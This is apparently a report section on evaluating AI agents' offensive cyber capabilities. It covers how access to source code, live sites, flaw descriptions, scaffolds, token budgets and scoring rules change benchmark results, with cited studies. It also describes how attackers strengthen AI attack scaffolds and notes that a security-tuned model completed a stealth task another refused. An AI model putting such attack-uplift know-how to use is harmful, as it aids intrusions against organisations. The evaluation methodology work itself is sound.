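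A company that runs a web service on its own servers never gives attackers a compiled copy of the software. They could steal the code, but that usually takes an intrusion or a helpful insider, and a test that assumes the theft has already happened measures only what comes afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for an intelligence service with a valuable target, but much less so for a criminal choosing among thousands of companies.

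How much retrying helps depends on whether a failed attempt changes the target. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or has identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful. The researchers tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing time, they raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best. Part of the gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one, but an attacker with a private copy can also make several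 attempts.

For stateful environments, Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets one attempt. Attackers can still prepare by building an imitation of the target from what they can observe and practising on it. They can also spread their attempts over many victims. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success across 100 companies is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, though each company still faces only a 2% risk. A regulator worried about harm anywhere should therefore be more willing to assume that attackers can retry than a single company that locks accounts and blocks suspicious addresses.

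There is decent evidence that attackers improve their scaffolds. In a 2026 analysis of accounts it had banned, Anthropic identified scaffolding as the more durable difference between higher-risk attackers and the rest. The higher-risk group built software that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input. Models can do some of this engineering themselves. When Wei and colleagues asked the model that powered their agent to redesign the agent's workflow, it produced versions that scored higher, though the results varied a lot between versions.

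Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, saw a much larger change when they repeated an earlier experiment. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that people with AI help had almost never solved the harder challenges in the original study. In the repeat, Claude Code, running newer Anthropic models, solved every challenge in under an hour. Both the models and the scaffold had improved, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Still, by April 2026 the first result was no longer a reliable limit on what attackers could do.

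A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better, as Peng and colleagues' tests with knowledge bases showed. A vendor's scaffold may also be better than anything most attackers can build. In that case, the published score already includes the scaffold's benefit, and adding an allowance for it would exaggerate the threat.

#### What the upper bound leaves out

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the test's tasks are at least as easy as real attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks, because criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old. A model given a browser's source code could fail on every difficult flaw in it and still break into a company through an old, unpatched one. Goemans and colleagues address this by asking evaluators to start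 from the easiest scenarios that could cause serious harm.

The test must also give the model generous access of every kind, including both the code and the live site. Given XBOW's results without the live site, a model with only the code might do worse than an attacker with only a browser. Every score also depends on the particular scaffold and budget used, so UK AISI treats its own results as a minimum. A test with generous access and a poor scaffold gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on what attackers will achieve.

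Goemans and colleagues call challenges that could undermine a safety argument "defeaters." For example, a state might train a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the evaluators lack, or an attacker might keep a better scaffold secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for such surprises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expands another part of their safety argument template, on novel kinds of attack, and accepts that its remaining defeaters leave the argument incomplete.

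If a model fails a test under favourable conditions, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability, as long as the tasks were easy enough and the evaluators tried hard to get it to succeed. A pass is weaker evidence that the model endangers a particular company, because an unfamiliar configuration, an in-house system or a defender who cuts off the connection might still stop it.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

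Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that we would still know little about a model's risk even if it easily passed the favourable test. Risk assessors identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, and on whether it makes new attacks possible or brings in new attackers.

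Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's phishing count fell sharply after a free domain-name service closed. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what held attackers back.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to help with at least 90% of the questions and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without letting complete novices carry out an attack. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction between answering an attacker's questions and enabling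 an attack still applies.

They consider the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. They agree that risk frameworks miss things, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities somehow. They wrote before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations, and those incidents make the objection look stronger. It supports testing capability widely, but a 70% success rate still doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of an attack.

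When choosing an access level, it helps to keep the estimate of the model's capability separate from the estimate of attackers' behaviour. If a developer withholds source code because "few attackers would bother to get it", the capability score depends on a guess about attackers that readers cannot see. It would be better to test with the code and state the guess separately.

#### Where in the attack the model helps

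*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim. It then identifies bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat on many targets. A model that makes a bottleneck easier to get through matters more than one that speeds up a stage attackers already found easy.

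"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" bases its choice of attack patterns partly on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and includes 50 newly commissioned challenges. It recommends that the tests include limited information and active defences where real attackers would face them. It also finds that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect later work such as avoiding detection, which a test with no defenders cannot measure.

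Their approach suggests giving the model the access a real attacker would have when they reach the stage being tested. A foothold inside the network is appropriate for testing how far an intruder could spread, but not for testing whether the model could get in.

The rule doesn't settle how many commands to allow the model. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, and concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or significantly assist a high-impact one. However, they stopped each attempt after 30 commands. Wei and colleagues found that a longer limit raised scores, with diminishing returns, so anyone who concludes that a model lacks an ability should show that more commands would not have changed that conclusion.

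### How a weak scaffold understates a model

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index has stricter access conditions than most of the tests above, but it probably understates what attackers could do with many of the models. Each model controls an attacker's machine and issues one command at a time, without a scaffold or a menu of tools. The index averages a score for finding flaws in compiled software and a score for how far the model gets in taking over a corporate network, with and without credentials. Booz Allen bases the scores on network traffic and logs rather than on the model's own account.

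In the first ranking, published in September 2026, Claude Mythos led with 80 points, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth of 18 with 13 points. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reports that the combination "rivaled" Mythos. The firm concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

The Next Web described this as a 67-point gap "closed by plumbing", which goes further than the evidence. Booz Allen does not report Sonnet's score with the harness or the number of runs, and it does not describe the harness in detail. It also does not say whether Sonnet matched Mythos at finding flaws, where Sonnet had scored zero, or only at taking over the network, where the original scores were 27 and 86. It is credible that scaffolds matter, given the spread that Peng and colleagues found with a single model, but the size of the effect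 in Booz Allen's test is unknown.

The firm has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It launched the index alongside Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, and customers have more reason to buy such a product if they believe that a cheap model can match the best one with a little extra software. The firm also claimed that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but according to The Next Web, nobody has verified this independently.

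The index may also overstate the threat to a well-staffed company. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and mentions intrusion-detection sensors, but does not describe anyone responding to them. Sanabria assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks, and objects that the report leaves out the cost of each attack. He also reads its charts as showing that some models take over the network reliably and others only occasionally. The column listing each model's furthest stage does not show this difference.

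Refusals can lower the scores as well. In the September tests, one OpenAI model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for security work completed it. The index's web page, updated on 28 October, lists 30 models and marks those that refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation from the provider (Booz Allen, 2026). Claude Opus 5 now leads and gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without credentials. The models are still tested without a scaffold, so the index remains a poor guide to which complete system is most dangerous.

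### Matching access to the question

The last column of the table lists what the reader would still not know after a well-run test.

| Question | Access to give the model | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model too weak to cross a danger threshold? | The most that the relevant attackers could plausibly get in every part of access, with safeguards and defences off, a strong scaffold and a budget raised until scores level off | After a success, whether the model could beat a defended target |
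| Has it crossed a threshold that specifies hardened systems? | The same information and scaffold, with all standard defences on and no human help | Whether attackers would use it |
| What could a software maker find in its own code? | Source code and a running copy | Faults in customers' configurations |
| Should a company buy this AI penetration tester? | Whatever the company will supply under the contract, on its own systems | How an uninvited attacker would do |
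| Would the company's staff notice an intruder? | An outsider's view or an ordinary account, with no warning to the staff | Flaws that a stealthy tester had no time to find |
| Could outsiders exploit the open-source software that a company runs? | The software's source code and a starting point on the internet, with no configuration details and defenders responding | The safety of in-house systems |
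| Could outsiders break into an in-house service? | The public address only, with defenders responding and no resets | What would happen if the code leaked |
| What could someone do with a stolen password? | An ordinary employee's account and no internal documents, with defenders responding | How likely the theft is |
| Which of two models is stronger? | Any one level, identical for both, with a strong scaffold for each | Whether the order would change at another level |

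## Testing the same tasks with and without inside information

Published scores often come from a different access level than the one that fits a reader's question. Readers can use the access gap, the difference in success rate due to access alone, to estimate how much the score might change. More information usually raises the success rate, though it can occasionally lower it.

### Why everything else must match

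Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, ran five scaffolds on the same 104 web security tasks. The scaffolds completed between 27% and 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5. Scores ranged from 27% to 49% even though the experiment did not test the effect of access to the target.

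Suppose a vendor had published the 49% result and mentioned that its model could read the source code, and an outside tester had then got 27% without the code, using the older model and a different scaffold. The 22-percentage-point difference would look like the effect of having the code, even if the code had made no difference.

The ranking of scaffolds changes with the model, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for the scaffold's effect. VulnBot was the best scaffold with GPT-4o, while PentestAgent was the best with GPT-5. Small changes to a single scaffold can also affect the score. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its score rose from 27% to 38%.

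The budget must also be the same with and without the hint, but the tasks need the most care because a model without a hint may try to exploit a different flaw from the one the testers intended. The scoring rule then determines whether that counts as a success.

### With and without a description of the flaw

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which is now more than two years old. The experiment gave GPT-4 five attempts at each of 15 real flaws in open-source software. The agent had a terminal, a web browser, web search and a code interpreter, and its scaffold was only 91 lines of code. In the one-day setting, it could also read the flaw's public description. Most of these descriptions came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a catalogue of known flaws.

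GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their descriptions and one (7%) without them, a gap of 80 percentage points. Both figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts with the description succeeded 40% of the time, but comparing that 40% with the 7% would give a misleading gap of 33 points, because the 7% allows five attempts per flaw.

Memorised solutions probably don't explain the high score. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, about the same rate as for the whole set.

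Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. That is true, but the agent also exploited the flaws it found itself far less often than those it had read about. The descriptions may have contained details that helped with the attack as well as pointing to the flaw. Or the agent may have identified some flaws in only one of its five attempts, which left it a single chance to exploit them. Five flaws are too few to show which explanation is right.

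Part of the gap may also have come from the simple scaffold. The agent took 24.3 actions on average with the description and 21.3 without it, so it did not search longer when it had more to find. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could hold in memory was partly responsible, and suggested adding a planning component and specialised sub-agents. According to *xOffense* (2025), teams of GPT-4 agents in a later experiment exploited 42% of 14 real web flaws in five attempts and 18% in one, both without a description. The two experiments tested different flaws, so their figures are not directly comparable, but 7% was clearly not the most GPT-4 could do without a description.

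#### When the description doesn't help

Some of the same researchers then built a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from 40 critical flaws in web applications. They ran GPT-4o on it in three scaffolds, with five attempts per task and up to 30 rounds of action per attempt. In the zero-day setting, the agent received the application's address and a list of eight outcomes that would count as success. The one-day setting added a short public description of the flaw.

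The size of the resulting gap is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The results section gives a best score of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but the introduction gives 13% as the best one-day score. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which compiles results on the benchmark, lists two sets of original scores, apparently for one and five attempts: 8.0% zero-day and 7.0% one-day, then 10.0% and 12.5%. With five attempts, the description therefore raised the best score by either 12 points or 2.5. With one attempt, it may have lowered the score by 1 point. Each figure is also the best of three scaffolds, so the zero-day and one-day scores being compared may come from different scaffolds.

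One of the scaffolds, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it had come across easier flaws than the ones described. In a payroll application, for instance, AutoGPT logged in as the administrator through a weakness in the login form, although the described flaw was on another page. This counted as a success because the agent only had to achieve one of the eight outcomes, by any route. A description can evidently send an agent to a harder flaw than it would have found on its own.

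A later audit found validity problems in the original evaluation, so *CyberEvolver* uses a newer version of the benchmark. The early scores are mainly of historical interest.

Scores on *CyberGym* (2025) have gone out of date quickly. The benchmark can supply different amounts of information about each flaw. In its main setting, which supplies a text description and the program's code, the best systems reproduced about 20% of the flaws at publication. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring at least 67%. This increase does not show how much the models still depend on the description, because measuring that requires scores for the same model at two or more levels of information.

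### Three levels of hint for 2026 models

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide such scores for more recent models. They tested six combinations of model and scaffold on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. All six got the same prompts, tools and limits: 150 steps for a web application, 500 for a network and two hours for either. The researchers repeated every test three times and varied how much they told the agent.

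| | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| Level 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| Level 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws, or hints such as where credentials have leaked |
| GPT-5.5 at level 0 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with more concrete hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

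GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the best scores. Its access gap was 16.9 points on the web applications and 14.6 points on the networks. GPT-4's gap in 2024 was much larger, at 80 points, but the comparison isn't fair because the tests used different flaws and different inside information. GPT-5.5 was given the page and type of a flaw, while GPT-4 was given a written description.

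On the web applications, knowing the right page helped most. Moving from level 0 to level 1 raised one system's score by 21.8 points, though Liu and colleagues don't name the system. Also telling the agents the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains. At level 0, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. The agents tended to stay on obvious pages and never reached many of the flaws. Source code would presumably have helped, since it lists pages a visitor might miss.

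A map of the network made little difference for several agents, because they still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to get from one to the next. Telling them about specific flaws helped more than the map did.

These percentages are averages over three runs. If a flaw counts as solved when any of the three runs solved it, GPT-5.5's level 0 score on the web applications rises from 16.1% to 28.2%, within five points of its average score when told where to look. A vendor could therefore remove most of this access gap by comparing the any-of-three score without hints to the average score with hints.

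#### How scoring changes the gap

Liu and colleagues credit an agent only if it exploits a flaw on their list at the listed address. Agents sometimes found real but unscored flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. An agent that explores freely at level 0 has more opportunity to find unlisted flaws than an agent with a list of pages to attack, so the measured gap is probably larger than the gap in the ability to find any flaw.

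CVE-Bench's more lenient rule has the opposite effect, because an agent without the description gets credit for whatever it finds. This rule is better for estimating the threat from an attacker, who rarely cares which flaw works. Testing whether a model would have found a particular dangerous flaw requires the stricter rule.

AgentCyberRange leaves out web flaws that an outsider could not exploit without knowing details of the code, and none of its web levels supplies source code. So it can't measure the gap between results with and without source code. If someone added a level with source code, the gap would probably be smaller than for software in general, because the benchmark excludes the flaws that require knowledge of the code.

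Refusals can also distort the gap between levels. In the network tests, Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue for safety reasons. That may have been half of the model's 24 runs at level 0 (three on each of eight networks). If a model refuses more often when the prompt names a specific flaw, the remaining runs at the two levels are not comparable. Testers should report the number of refusals at each level.

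### XBOW's test with and without source code

None of these experiments changed only the system's access to source code. XBOW's May 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview did, and it also removed the live site. A task counted as solved only if the system found a working exploit within 80 actions, each of which could be a command or a short program.

Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. When both models also had the site's source code, it missed 55% fewer. Both figures compare the two models at the same level of access, so they don't measure how much the source code helped either one. They are also relative, and Ziegler gives the underlying success rates only in charts.

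Readers can't tell from "42% fewer misses" how many flaws Mythos Preview finds unless they know how many Opus 4.6 missed. If Opus 4.6 had missed 60 of 100 flaws, Mythos Preview would miss about 35 and find about 65. If Opus 4.6 had missed only 10, Mythos Preview would miss about 6 and find about 94.

The two percentages imply that source code removed a larger proportion of Mythos Preview's misses than of Opus 4.6's, whatever the baselines were. If Opus 4.6 missed a share *a* of the flaws without source code and a share *b* with it, Mythos Preview missed 0.58*a* and 0.45*b*. Source code therefore changed Opus 4.6's misses by a factor of *b*/*a* and Mythos Preview's by a factor of (0.45*b*)/(0.58*a*), or about 0.78 × *b*/*a*. This fits Ziegler's view that Mythos Preview is especially good at reading code.

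But this doesn't show that Mythos Preview had the larger access gap. If Opus 4.6 missed 40% without the source code and 30% with it (invented figures), its gap would be 10 points. Mythos Preview would then miss 23.2% without the code and 13.5% with it, a gap of 9.7 points. The code would remove a larger share of Mythos Preview's misses but slightly fewer percentage points, because the model had fewer misses to begin with.

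Ziegler also recommends looking at odds, meaning the hit rate divided by the miss rate. Odds exaggerate differences near the top of the scale, so a rise from 80% to 90% turns odds of 4 to 1 into 9 to 1. They are useful for comparing strong models, but a company that wants to know how many of its flaws a tool will miss still needs the plain hit rate.

The ranking of the models depended on how XBOW measured the budget. Mythos Preview had a clear lead over Opus 4.6 and a smaller one over GPT-5.5 when the budget was counted in actions. Its lead was much clearer in output tokens, but it was no longer the best on estimated cost because it is so expensive to run. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reported that GPT-5.5 did better on a fixed token budget, whereas Ziegler wrote that Mythos Preview lost its lead on cost.

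#### Why the live site mattered more

XBOW's choice of tasks should favour testing with source code. Every flaw in the set is visible in the application's code, so in principle a model could find all of them without interacting with the site. Real sites also have configuration faults and other flaws that the code doesn't show, so source code is probably less useful on a typical site than on this benchmark.

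Removing access to the live site nevertheless reduced Mythos Preview's performance more than removing the source code did, and it reduced the other models' performance even more. This is fairly good evidence that the usual ranking of access levels, which puts source code at the top, can be wrong.

XBOW's result may overstate how much a model loses without access to the live site, for two reasons. First, XBOW counts only working exploits, and a model that cannot interact with the site has to write its exploit without seeing how the site responds. The loss might have been much smaller if the task had been to point out the faulty lines, which may be all a developer needs. Second, XBOW sells tests of live sites and ran the model with its own attack tools. It has probably put more work into tools for testing live sites than into tools for reading code, so a company that specialises in code review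 might measure a smaller loss.

The model did best when it had both the code and access to the site. It could find a lead in the code, test it on the site, and then build the exploit. A vendor's score from such a test is weak evidence of how well the model would do with only one of the two.

### Finding a flaw and then exploiting it

An attack from outside has to succeed at several stages, and a failure at any of them ends it. If a model finds a flaw 50% of the time and can exploit 80% of the flaws it finds, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. A benchmark that tells the model about the flaw measures only the exploitation rate, 80%. If the attack has a third stage that the model passes 70% of the time, the overall rate falls to 28%.

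In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the two stages separately. They set up 70 web targets with known flaws, each in its own container, and asked agents to identify each flaw by its CVE number. When an agent failed, the researchers gave it the correct number and let it continue. Without this step, an agent that failed to identify a flaw would also be counted as unable to exploit it, even though it never had the chance to try.

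The researchers tested two of the five scaffolds, which they call frameworks, on all 70 targets with both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They tested all five on a subset of 50 targets with Gemini 3 Pro. They ran every test with and without a knowledge base containing templates of working exploits. The table gives the results for the 50 targets. "Exploited" means that the agent exploited the target when it had the correct number, whether it found the number itself or the researchers supplied it.

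| Framework | Found, no knowledge base | Exploited, no knowledge base | Found, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Yu and colleagues summarise their findings as exploitation of up to 90% and reconnaissance of around 50%, which they describe as a large gap in capability. Most of this apparent gap comes from the knowledge base, which was available in the run that produced the 90% but not in the runs that produced the 50%. When neither stage had the knowledge base, exploitation led by at most 12 points, and the rates were identical for two of the five frameworks. With the knowledge base, four of the five found more flaws than they could exploit.

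The experiment is more useful for showing how the stages combine. The researchers counted 51 runs without the knowledge base in which an agent missed the flaw but exploited it after getting the number. If all 51 belong to the comparison of five frameworks, as their place in the paper suggests, it is possible to work out what would have happened without the researchers' help:

1. The five frameworks made 250 runs between them and found the flaw in 134, or 54%.
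2. They exploited it in 142 runs, 51 of them only after the researchers had stepped in. That leaves 91 runs in which an agent did both stages alone.
3. The agents therefore exploited 91 of the 134 flaws they had found, or 68%.
4. The overall success rate without help was 91 of 250, or 36%, which is 54% × 68%.

With the number supplied, the overall rate was 142 of 250, or 57%, so knowing which flaw to attack raised the rate by about 20 points.

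The exploitation rate to use in this calculation is the one for flaws the agents found themselves. They exploited 68% of those flaws but only 44% of the ones they had missed, presumably because a flaw that is easy to spot is often easy to exploit. Multiplying the 54% detection rate by the 57% exploitation rate for all flaws would give 31%, which is too low. Someone who has only a vendor's exploitation score has to guess how it relates to the flaws the model would find by itself. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the same method would have given far too high an estimate. Multiplying 33% by 87% predicts a 29% success rate without the description, but GPT-4's actual rate was 7%.

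The 54% depends on how Yu and colleagues define finding a flaw, which requires the agent to name its CVE number. An agent fails if it notices a weakness but can't name the number, and it can succeed without examining the flaw if it recognises an old version of a program and recalls the number. Neither outcome has much to do with software that a company wrote for itself, whose flaws have no CVE numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they rely on known flaws, and suggest that future tests supply only a flaw's location and general type.

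Having to find a flaw before exploiting it lowers the chance of success against that flaw, but a target may have several. If a system has three flaws and a model has an independent 40% chance of finding and exploiting each, the chance that at least one attack works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The end-to-end success rate per flaw therefore doesn't measure how safe the whole system is.

### When sceptics supply the code

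The same reasoning applies to those who think vendors exaggerate. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two security companies tried to reproduce its best-known discoveries with publicly available models. Their results became popular with sceptics. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus were among those who quoted one of the two.

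Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. AISLE took the function that contained Anthropic's showcased FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function was for, and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight recovered the full public explanation and another recovered part of it.

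AISLE showed the models only one of the enormous number of functions in an operating system, and it already knew that function was faulty. Some prompts also hinted at what kind of error to consider. The test therefore measures how often a model recognises a flaw when shown the right code, whereas Anthropic's search had to find the code first. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

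Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to such pieces of code anyway, so cheap models could do much of the work. That may be right, and AISLE's own system has found real flaws, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL. But the experiment began with the search already narrowed correctly, so it provides no evidence that a scaffold using these models could narrow it. AISLE also has an interest in the answer because its business depends on the system around the model being more valuable than the model.

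#### The same models on repaired code

A reader soon pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran both versions through seven of the models, in most cases three times each, and added the results to its post. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time.

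This makes the eight out of eight much less impressive, because a program that labeled every function vulnerable would have achieved the same score. False alarms also become a much bigger problem when the model has to search the code on its own. The repaired function closely resembles a faulty one, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than 13 in 19. But even at 5%, a model that read 10,000 sound functions would produce 500 false reports for somebody to check. Fort accepts the problem and takes it as further evidence that the surrounding system matters most.

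AISLE tested only how the models reasoned about exploitation. It told them which protections were missing and asked how an attacker might proceed. The models gave plausible answers, but nobody tried them out.

#### A less generous replication

The other company, Vidoc Security, gave its models less help. According to its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the testers named the file that contained the flaw but did not identify the lines. The model under test divided the file into pieces (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent examined each piece and could read the rest of the project.

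| | Anthropic's search | Vidoc's replication | AISLE's replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in view | The whole project | One named file, with the rest of the project available | One function |
| Who chose where to look | The model, by ranking files | Vidoc chose the file and the model divided it | AISLE |
| Hints about the flaw | None | None described | Some |
| Exploit | Built and run for FreeBSD | Not attempted | Discussed but not run |

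Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three, along with a flaw in the encryption library Botan. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another encryption library.

Anthropic had also assigned each copy of its model a single file, so Vidoc's conditions are closer to the original search than AISLE's are. The main difference is that Vidoc knew which file to choose. Vidoc reports spending less than $30 per file. Like the $50 for Anthropic's successful OpenBSD run, this figure excludes the cost of the rest of the search. At the full $30, a thousand files would cost $30,000, compared with under $20,000 for Anthropic's thousand OpenBSD runs.

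Vidoc Security says it reproduced the discovery of some flaws but not Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit. It concludes that the hard part is checking and prioritising what models find, and it sells a product for doing that.

Press coverage was less careful. In the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, The Decoder wrote that small open models "hunt" the same bugs, but the models had been given the relevant function and did not search for it. The article itself mentions that AISLE supplied code snippets.

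Neither company ran Mythos Preview in its own tests, so the results don't show how it compares with the other models at the same access level. Even the smallest model found the flaw in the isolated FreeBSD function, so that task would not have revealed a difference between them. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and the cheaper models the whole project, the same scaffold and the same spending limit, and would count false reports as well as discoveries.

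## Starting positions and defences in simulated networks

The experiments so far varied what a model knew about a program or a flaw. The outcome of an attack on a company network also depends on where the attack starts and who tries to stop it. Evaluators can study both in a cyber range, a simulated network whose builders decide these things in advance. Two ranges that imitate "a corporate network" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

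### How a range is built

Builders set up virtual machines to stand in for an organisation's servers and workstations, connect them, and divide the network into segments so that an intruder can't reach everything at once. They give the model a starting machine and an objective, such as control of a particular server. SpecterOps, an American security company, helps the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with this work. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to other evaluators and includes a note of thanks from the institute.

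Under assumed compromise, the model does not have to break into an outward-facing machine. It may also start with an employee's password or control of a company machine.

People who build a simulated network can plant a route, a chain of weaknesses from the starting position to the objective. They then know that a solution exists, how many steps it takes and roughly how hard it is. If a model fails, they can say how far it got. But a model that follows a planted route hasn't shown that it could find one nobody knew about.

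Irregular, an AI security lab, deliberately planted no attack route in its benchmark FrontierCyber, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). The benchmark leaves each target's real defences in place and gives the model only a goal and a starting point. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved target is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already examined the system and how many steps a working attack would need. It then checks the estimate against the models' results.

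Irregular also hides unique markers in protected places to detect partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a unique name. A browser should not be able to access the list of installed apps, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions. Even so, a complete failure on an open target is hard to interpret, because the target may have been impossible.

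Protections such as encrypted traffic or software that blocks suspicious programs work without anybody watching. A response requires a person or an AI agent to notice the intruder and act, for example by disabling an account. If nobody responds, the model doesn't have to avoid being noticed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range before December 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

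Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average in this small sample, accounting for 96 of roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.6 managed.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office technology. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since the test had hardly measured that ability.

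A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the seven-step Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview in April, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

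These scores also depended on a large token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in April, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* covers a separate AISI study of token budgets, in which no model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has capped some of its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million. Under that cap, every model in the study would have scored zero on The Last Ones, and a reader might have attributed the failure to the models instead of the cap.

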